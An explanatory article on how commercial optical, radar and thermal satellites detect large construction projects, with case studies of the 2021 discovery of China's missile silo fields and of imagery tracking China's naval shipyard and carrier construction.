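# How commercial satellites detect rapid construction of factories, shipyards and missile silos

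## What do commercial imaging satellites record?

In 2021, researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find large fields of missile silos that China was building in its northern and western deserts and had not announced. Commercial imaging satellites take pictures of the Earth's surface, which their owners sell mainly to governments, but also to companies, newspapers and universities. Researchers also use free satellite pictures from public bodies such as the European Space Agency (ESA). Most of these satellites circle the Earth in a little over an hour and a half, passing close to the poles. The Earth turns beneath them, so nearly all of its surface comes into range within days. Many also cross the equator at the same local time on every orbit, so the sun is at nearly the same angle in two pictures of a place taken a few days apart. Any difference between the pictures is then more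 likely to be a real change on the ground.

### Resolution

A satellite picture is a grid of pixels, and its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means finer detail. At 10 m resolution, a factory shed 100 m long and 50 m wide fills about 50 pixels. It appears as a pale block where there used to be a field, and no doors or vehicles can be seen. At 3 m the shed fills about 550 pixels, and its outline, the roads leading to it and the cleared ground around it are clear, but a lorry is only a short smear. At 50 cm the shed fills 20,000 pixels and a car about 30, so an analyst can count the cars outside and make out fences, transformers and rows of generators. At 30 cm a car covers about 90 pixels, and a cooling fan 1.5 m across is five pixels wide instead of three.

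Those last steps in resolution affect which equipment an analyst can identify. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 cm as the minimum resolution for identifying a data center's equipment. The small fans on some cooling units are clearly visible only at resolutions finer than 30 cm.

Coarse pictures are still useful, as the same guide shows with a data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free 10 m picture taken by ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites on October 14, 2024, shows the outline of the plot and a dark line inside it. A finer picture from a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road. Comparing the October picture with an older one could have shown that work had started, but not what the work was.

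### Wide views and close views

No single satellite photographs everything at 30 cm per pixel. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels in the same area, so going from 10 m pixels to 50 cm pixels produces 400 times as much data, which the satellite has to record, store and send to the ground. A telescope that resolves small objects also has a narrow field of view. *Deep Learning for Satellite Image Time Series Analysis* (Miller, Pelletier and Webb, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between fine detail and frequent pictures of large areas.

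Satellite designers mostly choose how much ground to spread the pixels over. According to the operators' figures, Sentinel-2 images a strip 290 km wide at 10 m per pixel, or 29,000 pixels across. SkySat, a close-up satellite run by the San Francisco company Planet, images a strip about 5.7 km wide at 50 cm per pixel, or about 11,500 pixels across. Sentinel-2's strip is about fifty times as wide but has less than three times as many pixels across.

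Operators can get around the trade-off by flying more satellites. Planet did this with its Doves, which measure 10 by 10 by 30 cm at launch. It launched 88 of them in February 2017 and 48 more that July, and since then the fleet has photographed nearly all of the world's land nearly every day at a resolution of 3 m. That figure is for the images Planet sells; ESA gives the current model's resolution as 3.7 m straight from the camera. According to ESA, the fleet can image 200 million square kilometres a day, more than all the land on Earth.

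The Doves and the Sentinels image the land surface routinely, whether or not anyone has asked for a picture. Close-up satellites mostly image places that customers have ordered. A customer names a place, and the operator points a satellite at it on a coming pass. This is called tasking. Planet's *SkySat* page describes 15 such satellites that can together return to any location up to ten times a day. That is the maximum for a chosen place, and the fleet does not cover the whole world even once a day. SkyFi's *Imagery Provider Specifications*, a reseller's guide for its customers, lists SkySat's revisit rate simply as daily. Revisit time here means the time between chances to image a place. It does not account for cloud, which can spoil a chance.

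Tasked satellites are good for examining a site but poor for finding one, because customers don't order pictures of places they have no reason to suspect. Analysts therefore search for unknown sites largely with lower-resolution satellites that cover everything.

Routine coverage also builds up an archive of past images, which for Planet's Dove satellites goes back to July 2014. Once analysts find a site, they can work backwards through the archive to the first disturbed ground and date the start of the project, even if no one was watching at the time. The archive has gaps because, until July 2023, Planet generally left images out of its catalogue if it could not align them with a map. Most of those images showed cloud.

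### Optical, radar and thermal pictures

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does, and their pictures are the easiest to read. They show colour, so fresh earth stands out against grass or old concrete, and they show shadows, from which an analyst can work out the height of a wall or a crane. Most also record near-infrared light, which the eye cannot see. Healthy plants reflect it strongly, so ground cleared of vegetation stands out. But optical pictures need daylight and a clear sky. The Doves take pictures only where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon, which rules out the far north in midwinter. Optical pictures also cannot show what is under a finished roof.

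Radar satellites supply their own illumination. The satellite sends radio pulses down to one side of its track and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Distance alone would make a poor picture, because an antenna small enough to launch sends out a beam that is kilometres wide at the ground. As the satellite moves, it receives echoes from the same object at many points along its path. To sharpen the picture, a computer combines these echoes as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of orbit had received them all. The technique is called synthetic aperture radar because the computer simulates the large antenna, or aperture.

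Radar works at night and during the monsoon because its radio pulses pass through cloud and need no sunlight. The images record shape, roughness and metal, but not colour. Still water and smooth tarmac appear dark because they deflect the pulses away from the satellite. Steel beams, fences and the corners where walls meet the ground appear bright because they reflect the pulses straight back, so a rising steel frame is a good radar target. The images are grainy and distorted, with tall structures appearing to lean towards the satellite. An untrained reader may well struggle to interpret a radar image of a building site, even if they could follow an optical image of it. This kind of radar also cannot show what is under a metal roof.

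Radar satellites also trade width for detail, and some operators let the customer choose. ICEYE, a Finnish company, offers resolutions of 50 cm, 1 m, 3 m or 15 m, according to SkyFi, and the coarse modes cover far more ground. The supply of radar pictures is still growing. SpaceX launched four radar satellites from Florida on December 4, 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*).

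Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. They also work at night, but cloud blocks their view. They add little on a bare building site, where not much gives off heat, but can later help show whether a finished plant is running. Until recently, commercial thermal images were too coarse to distinguish one building from the next. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1* page, the first high-resolution attempt, by the British company SatVu, was launched in June 2023 and worked only until that December.

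SatVu (2026) launched a working successor, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. SatNews (2026) reported the start of commercial service on June 29, with a resolution of 3.5 m and thermal video clips of up to a minute. The World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2* entry also lists the satellite as operational. At 3.5 m, the shed from earlier would fill about 400 pixels, enough to show whether one end was warmer than the other.

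Thermal images can reveal activity at a plant before its operator makes it public. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image of the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba taken on April 25, two days before the Cuban government announced that the plant had made its first products from domestic crude. The company presents this as early warning, but it released the image on May 7, ten days after the announcement, so the public learned of the restart from the government. Lorries, steam and full car parks are also evidence that a plant is working, so SatVu, which sells thermal data, overstates its case when it calls such data the only kind that can settle whether a plant is working and how hard. A hot roof also does not show what the machines beneath it are making.

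### The main systems in late 2026

The revisit times below are for whole fleets, and for the tasked systems they are best cases.

| System | Type | Resolution | Revisit time | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 (ESA) | Radar | 10 m | 6 days | Routine | Miller and colleagues |
| Sentinel-2 (ESA) | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | Routine | Miller and colleagues |
| Dove (Planet) | Optical | 3 m | About 1 day | Routine | Planet |
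| SkySat (Planet) | Optical | 50 cm | Up to 10 times a day | Tasked | Planet |
| Pelican (Planet) | Optical | 50 cm | Several times a day | Tasked | Planet's *Pelican* |
| ICEYE | Radar | 50 cm to 15 m | Varies with place and mode | Tasked | SkyFi |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | Thermal | 3.5 m | Single satellite; up to 20 times a day planned for a fleet of ten or more | Tasked | SatNews |

Pelican, Planet's newer high-resolution fleet, is planned to have 32 satellites and had nine by May 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). A second generation is meant to reach a resolution of 30 cm. Planet (2026) said in September that a new factory in Berlin would begin building satellites of that class in the autumn.

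Vantor, the American firm known until 2025 as Maxar Intelligence, and the European manufacturer Airbus already sell 30 cm pictures. Many of the close-up pictures of military sites in the press come from these two companies. BlackSky, also American, offers slightly coarser optical pictures, and its main selling points are speed and frequent passes. In radar, ICEYE's main American rivals are Capella Space and Umbra, whose most detailed pictures have pixels of 50 cm or less.

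### The visible stages of a building project

Large industrial buildings go up in much the same order everywhere, and most of the steps are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists sets out the sequence for data centres, and a factory or an assembly hall built on a steel frame follows it closely:

1. Clearing. Vegetation goes, the ground changes colour, and fences, site huts and temporary roads appear.
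2. Foundations. Dark or pale slabs spread across the plot and fix the size of the building.
3. Steel frame. Thin lines and long shadows rise above the slab.
4. Roof. The frame disappears under a flat, usually pale surface.
5. Cladding. Walls close the sides. Satellites looking straight down show little of this, and those looking at an angle show more.
6. Power and cooling equipment. Transformers, generators and fans arrive on the roof or beside the building.

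Land clearing and roofing are large enough to appear in images with 10 m resolution. Steel frames and equipment require finer resolution, and the equipment best distinguishes one kind of plant from another. The last step, switching the plant on, may leave no trace in optical images except more cars in the car park.

Construction of the Ajman data centre followed this sequence. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the site had two fenced yards and some storage units, which could have been for almost any kind of project. By mid-October the plot had a clear outline. The foundations were still incomplete in April 2025, and the frame went up over the summer. By November 13, 2025, about a year and a half after the first yards, the roof was well advanced but not finished.

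Khazna said in a press release on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and in late August the eastern end still had no steel. According to the guide, Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term the announcement was at least four months early. The discrepancy was easy to see from above because the frame had no roof yet. In the weeks before a roof goes on, images can also show the layout of the foundations, and with it how the builders plan to arrange the equipment inside.

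## How did analysts find China's missile silo fields in 2021?

A missile silo is a deep, concrete-lined shaft that holds one missile upright and ready to launch. Unlike factory builders, China's silo builders usually put up a roof first, then dug the shaft beneath it and removed the roof some months later. The roofs hid the most sensitive stage of the work, but they were large, unusual and much the same from one silo to the next, so analysts who had seen them at a small site they already knew could look for them elsewhere. China had about 20 silos in service in the summer of 2021, when analysts published the locations of about 260 more suspected silos at three new sites within six weeks.

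### The pattern at Jilantai

The small site was a training area near Jilantai, in the deserts of Inner Mongolia. China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, practises there with its mobile launchers. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described new silos there in September 2019, and by February 2021 he had counted 16. According to *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, published by the federation, work began on the first in 2016, on the next four in 2018 and on the other 11 in late 2020. The silos were 2.2 to 4.4 km apart, presumably so that one nuclear warhead could not destroy two of them.

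Kristensen had a subscription to high-resolution pictures from Maxar (now Vantor), but using them to search the whole training area, nearly 2,100 square kilometres, would have cost too much. Most of Google Earth's pictures of the area dated from 2013 and 2014. So he looked for new structures in the free Sentinel pictures, then examined those structures in Maxar's.

Builders had covered the first silos at Jilantai with solid sheds, but they covered the newer ones with inflated domes like those over indoor tennis courts. A line of identical domes a few kilometres apart in an empty desert is unusual, so it gave analysts a signature, a visible feature that points to one particular use of a site.

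In the same article, Kristensen suggested that China might build a couple of new silo clusters at its existing missile bases. China had already been working for eleven months on a far larger cluster about 750 km to the west.

### The search near Yumen

Decker Eveleth found that larger field by looking through Planet's pictures of north-western China. He had been a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in Monterey, California, and had already helped its China specialist, Jeffrey Lewis, draw up a list of the Rocket Force's units. He found dozens of shelters like those at Jilantai in a desert basin west and south-west of the city of Yumen, in Gansu province.

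Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 silos under construction for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from China to the United States. The silos covered some 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour. The Washington Post published the news on June 30, 2021, in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021), which gave the count as 119.

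Eveleth needed images that were both wide and fairly detailed. A high-resolution frame covered about 30 square miles, according to Lewis and Eveleth, so photographing the whole field once would have taken at least 24 frames, with no overlap. A customer who knew where the field was could have ordered that many, but nobody outside government had a reason to. Searching Gansu alone, which covers more than 400,000 square kilometres, would have taken over 5,000 frames, and the silos could have been in any of several provinces. Even if a frame had happened to fall in the middle of the field, it would have contained only about five sites on average, too few to show how far the grid extended.

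Planet's Dove satellites, by contrast, had routinely photographed the whole basin at 3 m resolution. Lewis and Eveleth concluded that finding and describing the field would have been impossible without such frequent, wide-area images. They began working with Planet to choose sites for daily close-up SkySat images only after the field was found.

The analysts first said that construction began after February 2021, but they later found work in older satellite images that they had overlooked, dating from March 2020. This work was easy to miss because it consisted of 11 solid sheds, built between March and October 2020 and scattered over a very large desert. Most of the other shelters, nearly all of them domes, appeared after February 2021. The detection lag, from the first visible groundwork to the public identification of the site, was therefore about 15 months, but most of the field had been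 there for less than five months.

That is the lag for the public, but American intelligence agencies may well have known sooner. In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress that China's forces were undergoing a "breathtaking expansion". Kristensen and Korda (2021) note that US defence officials had been predicting for several years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, but had given the public no supporting details.

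### Hami and Ordos

Less than a month later, on July 26, Matt Korda and Kristensen announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* that they had found a second field of suspected silos near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, put the number of silos at 110 and the distance from the Yumen field at about 236 miles (380 km). They date the start of work to March 2021, and Kristensen and Korda date it to February, so the announcement came four or five months after work began.

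On August 12 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reported a third field in Hanggin Banner, a district of the city of Ordos in Inner Mongolia. Analysts call the field either Hanggin Banner or Ordos. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, the institute's Rod Lee compared Sentinel-2 pictures taken between May 16 and August 9. He counted at least 29 sites in two clusters, 13 of them with domes and the rest cleared or partly dug. He knew of no Rocket Force unit nearby that might have led him to the place. He based his conclusion on the spacing, digging and domes, which resembled those at the earlier sites. Work had begun by mid-May, about three months before he published.

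Lee's find qualifies what Lewis and Eveleth said about Planet. One of the round domes at Ordos fills only about 47 of Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels, but someone who already knew what a silo field looked like could still count domes and cleared plots. Both finds required wide, regular coverage, but they may not have needed Planet's 3 m detail.

The lag between the start of construction and discovery fell from 15 months to about three over the summer. Analysts were now searching for a known pattern, which surely helped. But some of the fall was inevitable, because a field begun in spring and found in August could have gone unnoticed for only a few months. The figures also leave out any fourth field that nobody found. Admiral Richard evidently thought the search worth continuing, and TWZ's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reported his appeal to the public on the same day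 as Lee's find. In 2022, Faust's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* used the geography of the three known fields to suggest where analysts should look next.

The early counts were rough because the fields were only partly built. Lee expected Ordos to have at least 30 to 36 silos, assuming that the Rocket Force adds launchers in groups of six or twelve. Ordos ended up with 90. Hami grew from 110 to 120, and the count for Yumen settled at 110, for a total of 320 across the three fields.

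### From shelter to silo

Analysts got better evidence of silos when a site was uncovered than when a dome hid the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, written in the autumn of 2021, cautions that identical domes at Jilantai, Yumen and Hami suggest the sites are connected but do not prove that the same work was going on under each.

Crews sometimes started digging before the shelter went up. At one Jilantai silo, pictures from early August 2019 showed a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 m wide. The following month, a solid shed covered both. Warrick describes similar circular pits at Yumen sites that had no dome. Several pictures also showed large semicircular forms lying on the ground, which crews may lower into the hole and join to make the shaft wall. Few other buildings in a desert need a deep round hole lined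 with curved wall sections.

Lewis and Eveleth found another clue in the trenches between the sites. The trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each of several half-buried structures to ten different silo sites. They thought the structures were launch control centres, from which a crew would fire the missiles. The US Air Force's Minuteman missiles also have one control centre for every ten silos.

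By the autumn, builders had removed more than 40 shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen. This exposed what appeared to be a hatch on a raised mound of earth, with a few small buildings beside it and a road with a wide turn for long vehicles. The uncovered sites at Jilantai had the same features. A Maxar picture from that summer showed what looked like a crew loading a missile into one of the older silos there, and on October 29 a Planet satellite photographed a crane working over the silo's open shaft. Construction at Jilantai was further along than at the other fields, so it gave analysts an idea of what the dome shelters elsewhere were covering.

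Analysts also had one radar image taken through a dome. Radar cannot penetrate a metal roof, but much of its signal can pass through fabric. In July 2021 the radar company Capella Space imaged a dome at Yumen. The image clearly showed the frame of the airlock, and it showed the outlines of some structures inside. There seemed to be a lot of activity at the centre, where the shaft ought to be. The Federation's analysts found it hard to make out much else, so the image was consistent with a silo but would not have identified one by itself.

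Radar was later more useful for following progress across a whole field. Researchers at the University of Tokyo's ROLES laboratory found that 75 of the 110 known sites at Hami appeared as bright spots in radar images. They inferred that the other 35 were finished. That is plausible, because a low mound with a flat hatch reflects much less radar than a building site full of steel. However, a site where little work had started could look just as dark.

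### Why the domes gave the sites away

While a dome was up, it kept optical satellites from recording how thick the shaft's walls were, what equipment went into the shaft and in what order. China had also hidden earlier silos under large rectangular covers and camouflage nets, according to declassified American reports from the 1970s and 1980s.

The domes were probably meant more to protect the work from the weather than to hide it. Winter temperatures around Jilantai fall below -25°C, and concrete poured in such cold can freeze and crack. The desert sites also have sandstorms. A heated dome let crews work all year, and they could put one up or take it down in a couple of days.

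The domes were far easier to see from above than the silos. The standard rectangular model covered about 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels in a 3 m Planet image. The finished silo lids at Jilantai were about 6 m across and covered roughly three pixels, and even the wide outer pit would have filled only about 20. Each dome therefore marked a silo with a shape nearly 150 times the area of its lid, and the builders used the same kind of dome more than a hundred times at regular intervals. A camouflage net the size of the pit would have been much harder to spot.

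The domes varied in size and shape. Many at Hami were about 20 m longer than the standard model, and builders at Yumen lengthened some of theirs to match. Ordos had round ones. The Federation's analysts attributed these differences to practical needs such as working space. They did little to disguise the fields, since the spacing and the work around each dome stayed much the same.

### Wind farms, decoys and a deliberate show

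The hatches that appeared when the domes came down largely ruled out some people's suggestion that the Yumen field as a whole was a wind farm. The suggestion was reasonable at first because this part of Gansu has some of the largest wind farms in China, and building one also begins with many round pits connected by cable trenches. The Federation's analysts found wind farm sites that looked somewhat like a silo field in low-resolution images. But the structures at those sites were much closer together than the silos, and higher-resolution images showed that they were also much smaller and quite different in shape. There may be some turbines among the silos at Yumen, as there are near some American silos.

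Others wondered whether the shafts were for interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. TWZ's *Is China Reviving America's Cold War-Era "Shell Game" ICBM Deployment Strategy?* points out that Yumen would be a poor place for interceptors, given where an attack would probably come from.

The decoy theory was more serious, and Lewis favoured it. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile. The Soviet Union would not have known which shelters were full, so it would have had to attack all of them. China could do the same with silos, and Lewis said that 120 silos might mean 120 missiles or only 12. China had dug shallow holes resembling silos before, to protect its older missiles. The tight grid at Yumen also looked more like the American plan than like China's other missile bases. Eveleth, who had found the field, did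 not take a side.

Kristensen and Korda doubted the shell game theory once there were three fields. They asked why China would need more than one large field for a shell game. Their objection has some force but is not conclusive, because more empty silos would give an attacker more targets wherever they were. Pictures of the construction could not show what China would put in the silos, but analysts had found silos whether or not the theory was right.

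China may also have wanted the silos to be seen. John Culver, a retired CIA analyst, said they were so close together that they "almost dare" an enemy to think about attacking them. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the builders made no visible effort to disguise a regular grid in open desert. But China did not announce the silos, and on July 30, 2021, its foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami.

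China most likely expected foreign satellites to see the fields and tried to hide only the details. If so, the discoveries are weak evidence of how well commercial satellites would detect a project whose builder wanted to hide its existence. They show that analysts will find an open, repetitive project the size of a small county, but not that they would find a single disguised building.

### What has come out since

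The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military said that China had loaded missiles into at least some of the silos. The next edition, published on December 23, 2025, said that China had probably loaded DF-31-class missiles into more than 100 silos in the three fields, about a third of the total. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) adds that the same report disclosed a December 2024 test in which China launched several ICBMs in quick succession. The Pentagon took this as a sign that China could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly.

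In 2021, Lewis and Eveleth expected a different missile, the newer DF-41. Pictures of the lids at Jilantai had shown that those silos were too small for China's large, older DF-5 but could have held either the DF-41 or the DF-31.

Commercial images have not confirmed the loading. The Federation of American Scientists still monitors all three fields but has not found enough evidence in the images to support the Pentagon's figure. In May 2026, the American public radio station WLRN carried a report that Korda could see the sites in great detail but could not confirm whether any of the fields held warheads (WLRN, 2026). A closed hatch looks the same whether the shaft below holds a missile or is empty. To see inside, a satellite has to pass over in clear weather while a crew has the hatch open, as happened at Jilantai in 2021.

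Outside researchers have had to rely on less direct evidence. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), an annual estimate of China's forces, could match the Pentagon's total for Chinese warheads only by assigning some of them to a significant number of the new silos. This is reasonable but not an independent check, because it starts from the Pentagon's total. According to TWZ's *A Guide To China's Growing Long-Range Nuclear Missile Arsenal*, the State Department has said that US intelligence expects every silo to have a missile eventually. That would rule out the shell game, but nobody outside government can test it yet.

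It is also unclear whether the silos work. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, the previous year's edition of the estimate, mentions January 2024 reports of a US intelligence assessment that blamed corruption in the Rocket Force for serious faults. Some silo lids reportedly did not work properly, and some missiles may have contained water instead of fuel (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*). Satellite images might show that a lid never opens, but probably not that a missile contains water.

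China said almost nothing about the silos for five years. In July 2026, state television broadcast a documentary in which a military engineer, Cui Daohu, talked about building missile positions and called them the country's "strategic trump cards". The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, in *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), called this the first time since 2021 that anyone directly connected to the Chinese state had spoken publicly about the silo project. But Cui did not say which missile the positions were for, and he may not have been talking about the three desert fields. The Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) took him to mean the DF-5, which China keeps in older silo areas and for which it is also building new silos.

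Construction at Hami has spread well beyond the silos. In *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) reported for Reuters on more than 80 pads in the surrounding desert, along with bunkers and communications sites. Three analysts who studied the satellite images for Reuters thought the pads might be for mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries, and that other buildings might be for electronic warfare or command. If they are right, China is preparing to defend the silos and to keep other missiles moving around nearby, which would make a surprise attack on the field less likely to succeed.

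The network includes two large octagonal bases, which Asia Times describes as command and communications hubs in its summary of the Reuters findings. Dirt roads and cable conduits connect them to the pads. A third, less developed octagon appears to be a target range with mock-ups of Western aircraft. China built the two hubs over about six years, so work on them began before Korda and Kristensen found the silo field. Analysts had been checking the silos regularly since 2021, but the full extent of the construction around them did not become public until May 2026.

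New designs still tend to appear first at Jilantai. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes a launcher there that seems to be shallower than an ICBM silo and able to fire several missiles. The institute thinks it may be for shorter-range weapons, though the pictures are not conclusive. Analysts have not reported copies elsewhere, but some may still be found, as happened with the domes after February 2021.

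## What has imagery shown of China's naval shipyard expansion?

Analysts already knew where China's main naval shipyards were and checked them regularly, whereas they had to search for the silo fields. They have therefore used satellite images of the shipyards mainly to measure how fast the yards are growing and to count the ships they produce.

A shipyard is hard to hide at any stage. It needs a waterfront, and when it runs out of room it often expands onto reclaimed land, which moves the coastline. Crews assemble large ships in drained dry docks, then flood the docks to float the hulls out. The tall gantry cranes that straddle the docks cast long shadows. A yard can assemble hulls under a roof, but they still have to come outside to reach the water. After launch, a warship spends months or years at an open quay while crews install weapons, sensors and other equipment.

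### Changxing Island

The largest expansion is on Changxing Island, at the mouth of the Yangtze near Shanghai. In 2005 the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation began moving its Jiangnan yard there from central Shanghai. *Changxing Island* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the new yard's area as 5.6 square kilometres. From 2016 to 2020 the yard grew by nearly a third, gaining assembly halls and a 930 m by 300 m basin for fitting out large ships.

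These areas depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. An earlier study, CSIS's *Analysis of Jiangnan Shipyard*, gave about 7 square kilometres for 2011 and 11.5 for 2018, because it included warehouses, housing and assembly plants built next door. Combining the first figure from one study with the last from the other would make the yard appear to have doubled in size.

The corporation broke ground on a second yard beside Jiangnan on January 4, 2021, to replace its old Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai. The new yard covers 4.3 square kilometres. In January 2023 earth still filled most of its fitting-out basin. By April 23 water covered nearly all of it, and Funaiole and colleagues measured the basin at about 760 m by 280 m and the new dry dock at 650 m by 94 m. In an earlier Covert Shores article, *Chinese Navy Expansion*, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton had estimated from the dock's unfinished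 walls that it was about 90 m by more than 400 m, close on width but well short on length. Both structures are large enough to find in a free 10 m image, where the basin fills more than 2,000 pixels and the dock about 600.

The builders finished that part of the yard in September 2023, according to CSIS's *China's Massive Next-Generation Amphibious Assault Ship Takes Shape*. By July 4, 2024, the dock held three frigates and the first Type 076, an amphibious assault ship with a flight deck of about 260 m by 52 m. The yard officially began operating on May 19, 2025, according to iMarine News, ten months after satellites photographed the warships in its dock.

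The plan for the yard was public, and Janes' *Hudong-Zhonghua shipyard to relocate to Changxing Island near Shanghai* included the owner's picture of it. But satellite images did not make clear who owned the yard or what it was for. Naval News' *Chinese Navy Growth* first attributed the site to Jiangnan and suggested that China might want it for nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, then corrected the owner to Hudong-Zhonghua. Marine Insight's *Hudong-Zhonghua Unveils Massive Smart Shipyard To Boost LNG Carrier Production* says the finished yard would raise output from six gas tankers a year to more than ten. Hudong-Zhonghua builds both warships and merchant ships, so the size of the dock does not show how much of it the navy will use.

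### The covered halls at Huludao

The Bohai yard at Huludao, on China's north-eastern coast, builds nuclear-powered submarines indoors. Khanna (2024), in *The Nuclear Submarine Building Capacity of China's Bohai Shipyard*, measured the yard in Google Earth images going back to 2003. Between 2008 and 2015 the yard reclaimed 185 acres (0.75 square kilometres) on its eastern side, bringing its total area to 1,320 acres (5.3 square kilometres).

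Two new assembly halls stand on the reclaimed land. The first, completed by 2019, measures 288 m by 135 m and has 12 bays, each long enough for one submarine. The second, built between 2019 and 2021, measures 315 m by 130 m and has eight larger bays, which Khanna thinks are for ballistic-missile submarines. With the four bays in the old hall, Huludao has room for 24 boats, more than any other submarine yard Khanna examined. He also infers that a smaller building is for handling reactor fuel, because a picture from October 2017 shows its double walls before the roof was added.

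The Huludao yard started building a new harbour in early 2022. Covert Shores' *Further Expansion Of China's Nuclear Submarine Shipyard* dates the first signs of the harbour wall to June 2022, but Sutton wrote in 2023 that the wall had become easy to spot only in recent months. Evidently, analysts may not notice new work at once, even when the structure is large and they check the site regularly.

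Submarine parts sometimes lie outside the halls. In April 2022, Covert Shores' *Satellite Imagery Shows Progress In China's New Submarine Construction* described a hull section 9 to 10 m across on the rails by the new halls. Sutton expected China's next generation of submarines to be wider, so he suggested the section belonged to an improved version of the Type 093 attack submarine. The yard launched the first submarine of that version the following month.

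A finished submarine rolls out of the hall on rails and enters a shed where crews probably paint it and add sound-absorbing tiles. It then crosses about 900 m of concrete to a pontoon resting in a shallow dock. Crews flood the dock, float the pontoon sideways into a deeper dock, then sink the pontoon so that the submarine floats. Satellites can photograph the submarine at several points along this route, but only after its hull is complete.

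### Measuring the carrier at Dalian

A ship built in the open is much easier to follow. Analysts can measure it against objects of known size. Janes (2026), the defence publisher, scaled the hull of a supply ship under construction near Guangzhou against the dock, the cranes and neighbouring ships, and estimated that it was about 271 m by 37 m. Analysts can also use frequent images to date the launch. The ship was still in its dock on July 9, but on July 12 it was at a quay and water filled the dock, so Janes concluded that the yard had launched it in between.

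China's fourth aircraft carrier, which analysts call the Type 004, is under construction at Dalian, in the same dry dock where the yard built China's second carrier. In May 2025 satellites photographed supporting blocks laid out on the dock floor in the shape of a very large hull, according to The Space Review. A year later the hull was about 286 m long and 46 m wide. *China's Next Aircraft Carrier Is Taking Shape* (Trevithick, 2026) gives a length of about 320 m in August 2026, and by October CSIS had measured 322 m.

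The finished ship will be longer and much wider than those figures, because a carrier's sides spread outwards as they rise towards the flight deck. Its predecessor, the Fujian, is about 303 m long at the waterline but 316 m overall, and its deck is 76 m wide. Cole reports in *China's Next Aircraft Carrier Shaping Up To Be World's Biggest* that Janes expects the new hull to reach 336 to 339 m once the bow is complete. That would make it about as long as the largest American carrier, the Gerald R. Ford.

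*A New Supercarrier Emerges* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ship's launch date by comparing it with the Fujian. In October 2026 the new ship was at roughly the stage the Fujian had reached in May 2021, about a year before the Fujian's launch, so it could enter the water in late 2027. This method has worked fairly well before. CSIS used earlier ships to predict that the Type 076 would launch in the first half of 2025, and it launched on December 27, 2024.

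The carrier's propulsion is harder to infer. Rahmat (2025) reported in *China begins construction of nuclear-powered aircraft carrier* that two compartments, each 15 m square, had appeared inside the hull by November 2025. He took them as a sign of two reactors. The Fujian, which is not nuclear-powered, had no such compartments at the same stage, according to *A New Supercarrier Emerges*, a summary of the CSIS work by the Mexican university UDLAP. The compartments also broadly resemble those on American nuclear carriers. An Associated Press investigation in 2024 found that China had built a prototype naval reactor on land, linked to the institute that designs its carriers.

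CSIS is nearly certain that the ship is an aircraft carrier but rates nuclear propulsion only as likely. That caution seems right, because the published images show spaces that would suit reactors but not the reactors themselves. Rahmat also says the compartments probably have shielding made of boron-treated materials and dense metals, but an overhead image cannot show what a wall is made of. Satam (2026) reported in *China's Fourth Aircraft Carrier Continues to Take Shape in New Satellite Images* that more of the flight deck was in place on November 12, and the finished deck will cover the compartments. Later images may still help show whether the ship is nuclear-powered, because only a conventional carrier needs an exhaust funnel.

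### Counting submarines at Huludao

Roofs hide this stage of the work at Huludao, so some analysts have started from the size of the halls. Defense News' *China's new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree* (2026) notes that the two new halls could in theory hold 20 attack submarines at once, though the number actually inside could be much lower.

Submarine output per bay varies widely between shipyards, according to Khanna's figures. Electric Boat in the United States has two bays and completes about 0.7 submarines a year, or 0.35 per bay. Barrow in Britain has four bays and completes about 0.3 a year, or less than 0.08 per bay. If Huludao's 20 new bays worked at those rates, the yard would produce between 1.5 and seven submarines a year. The actual output depends on how long each boat stays in its bay and how many bays are empty, which satellite images cannot show.

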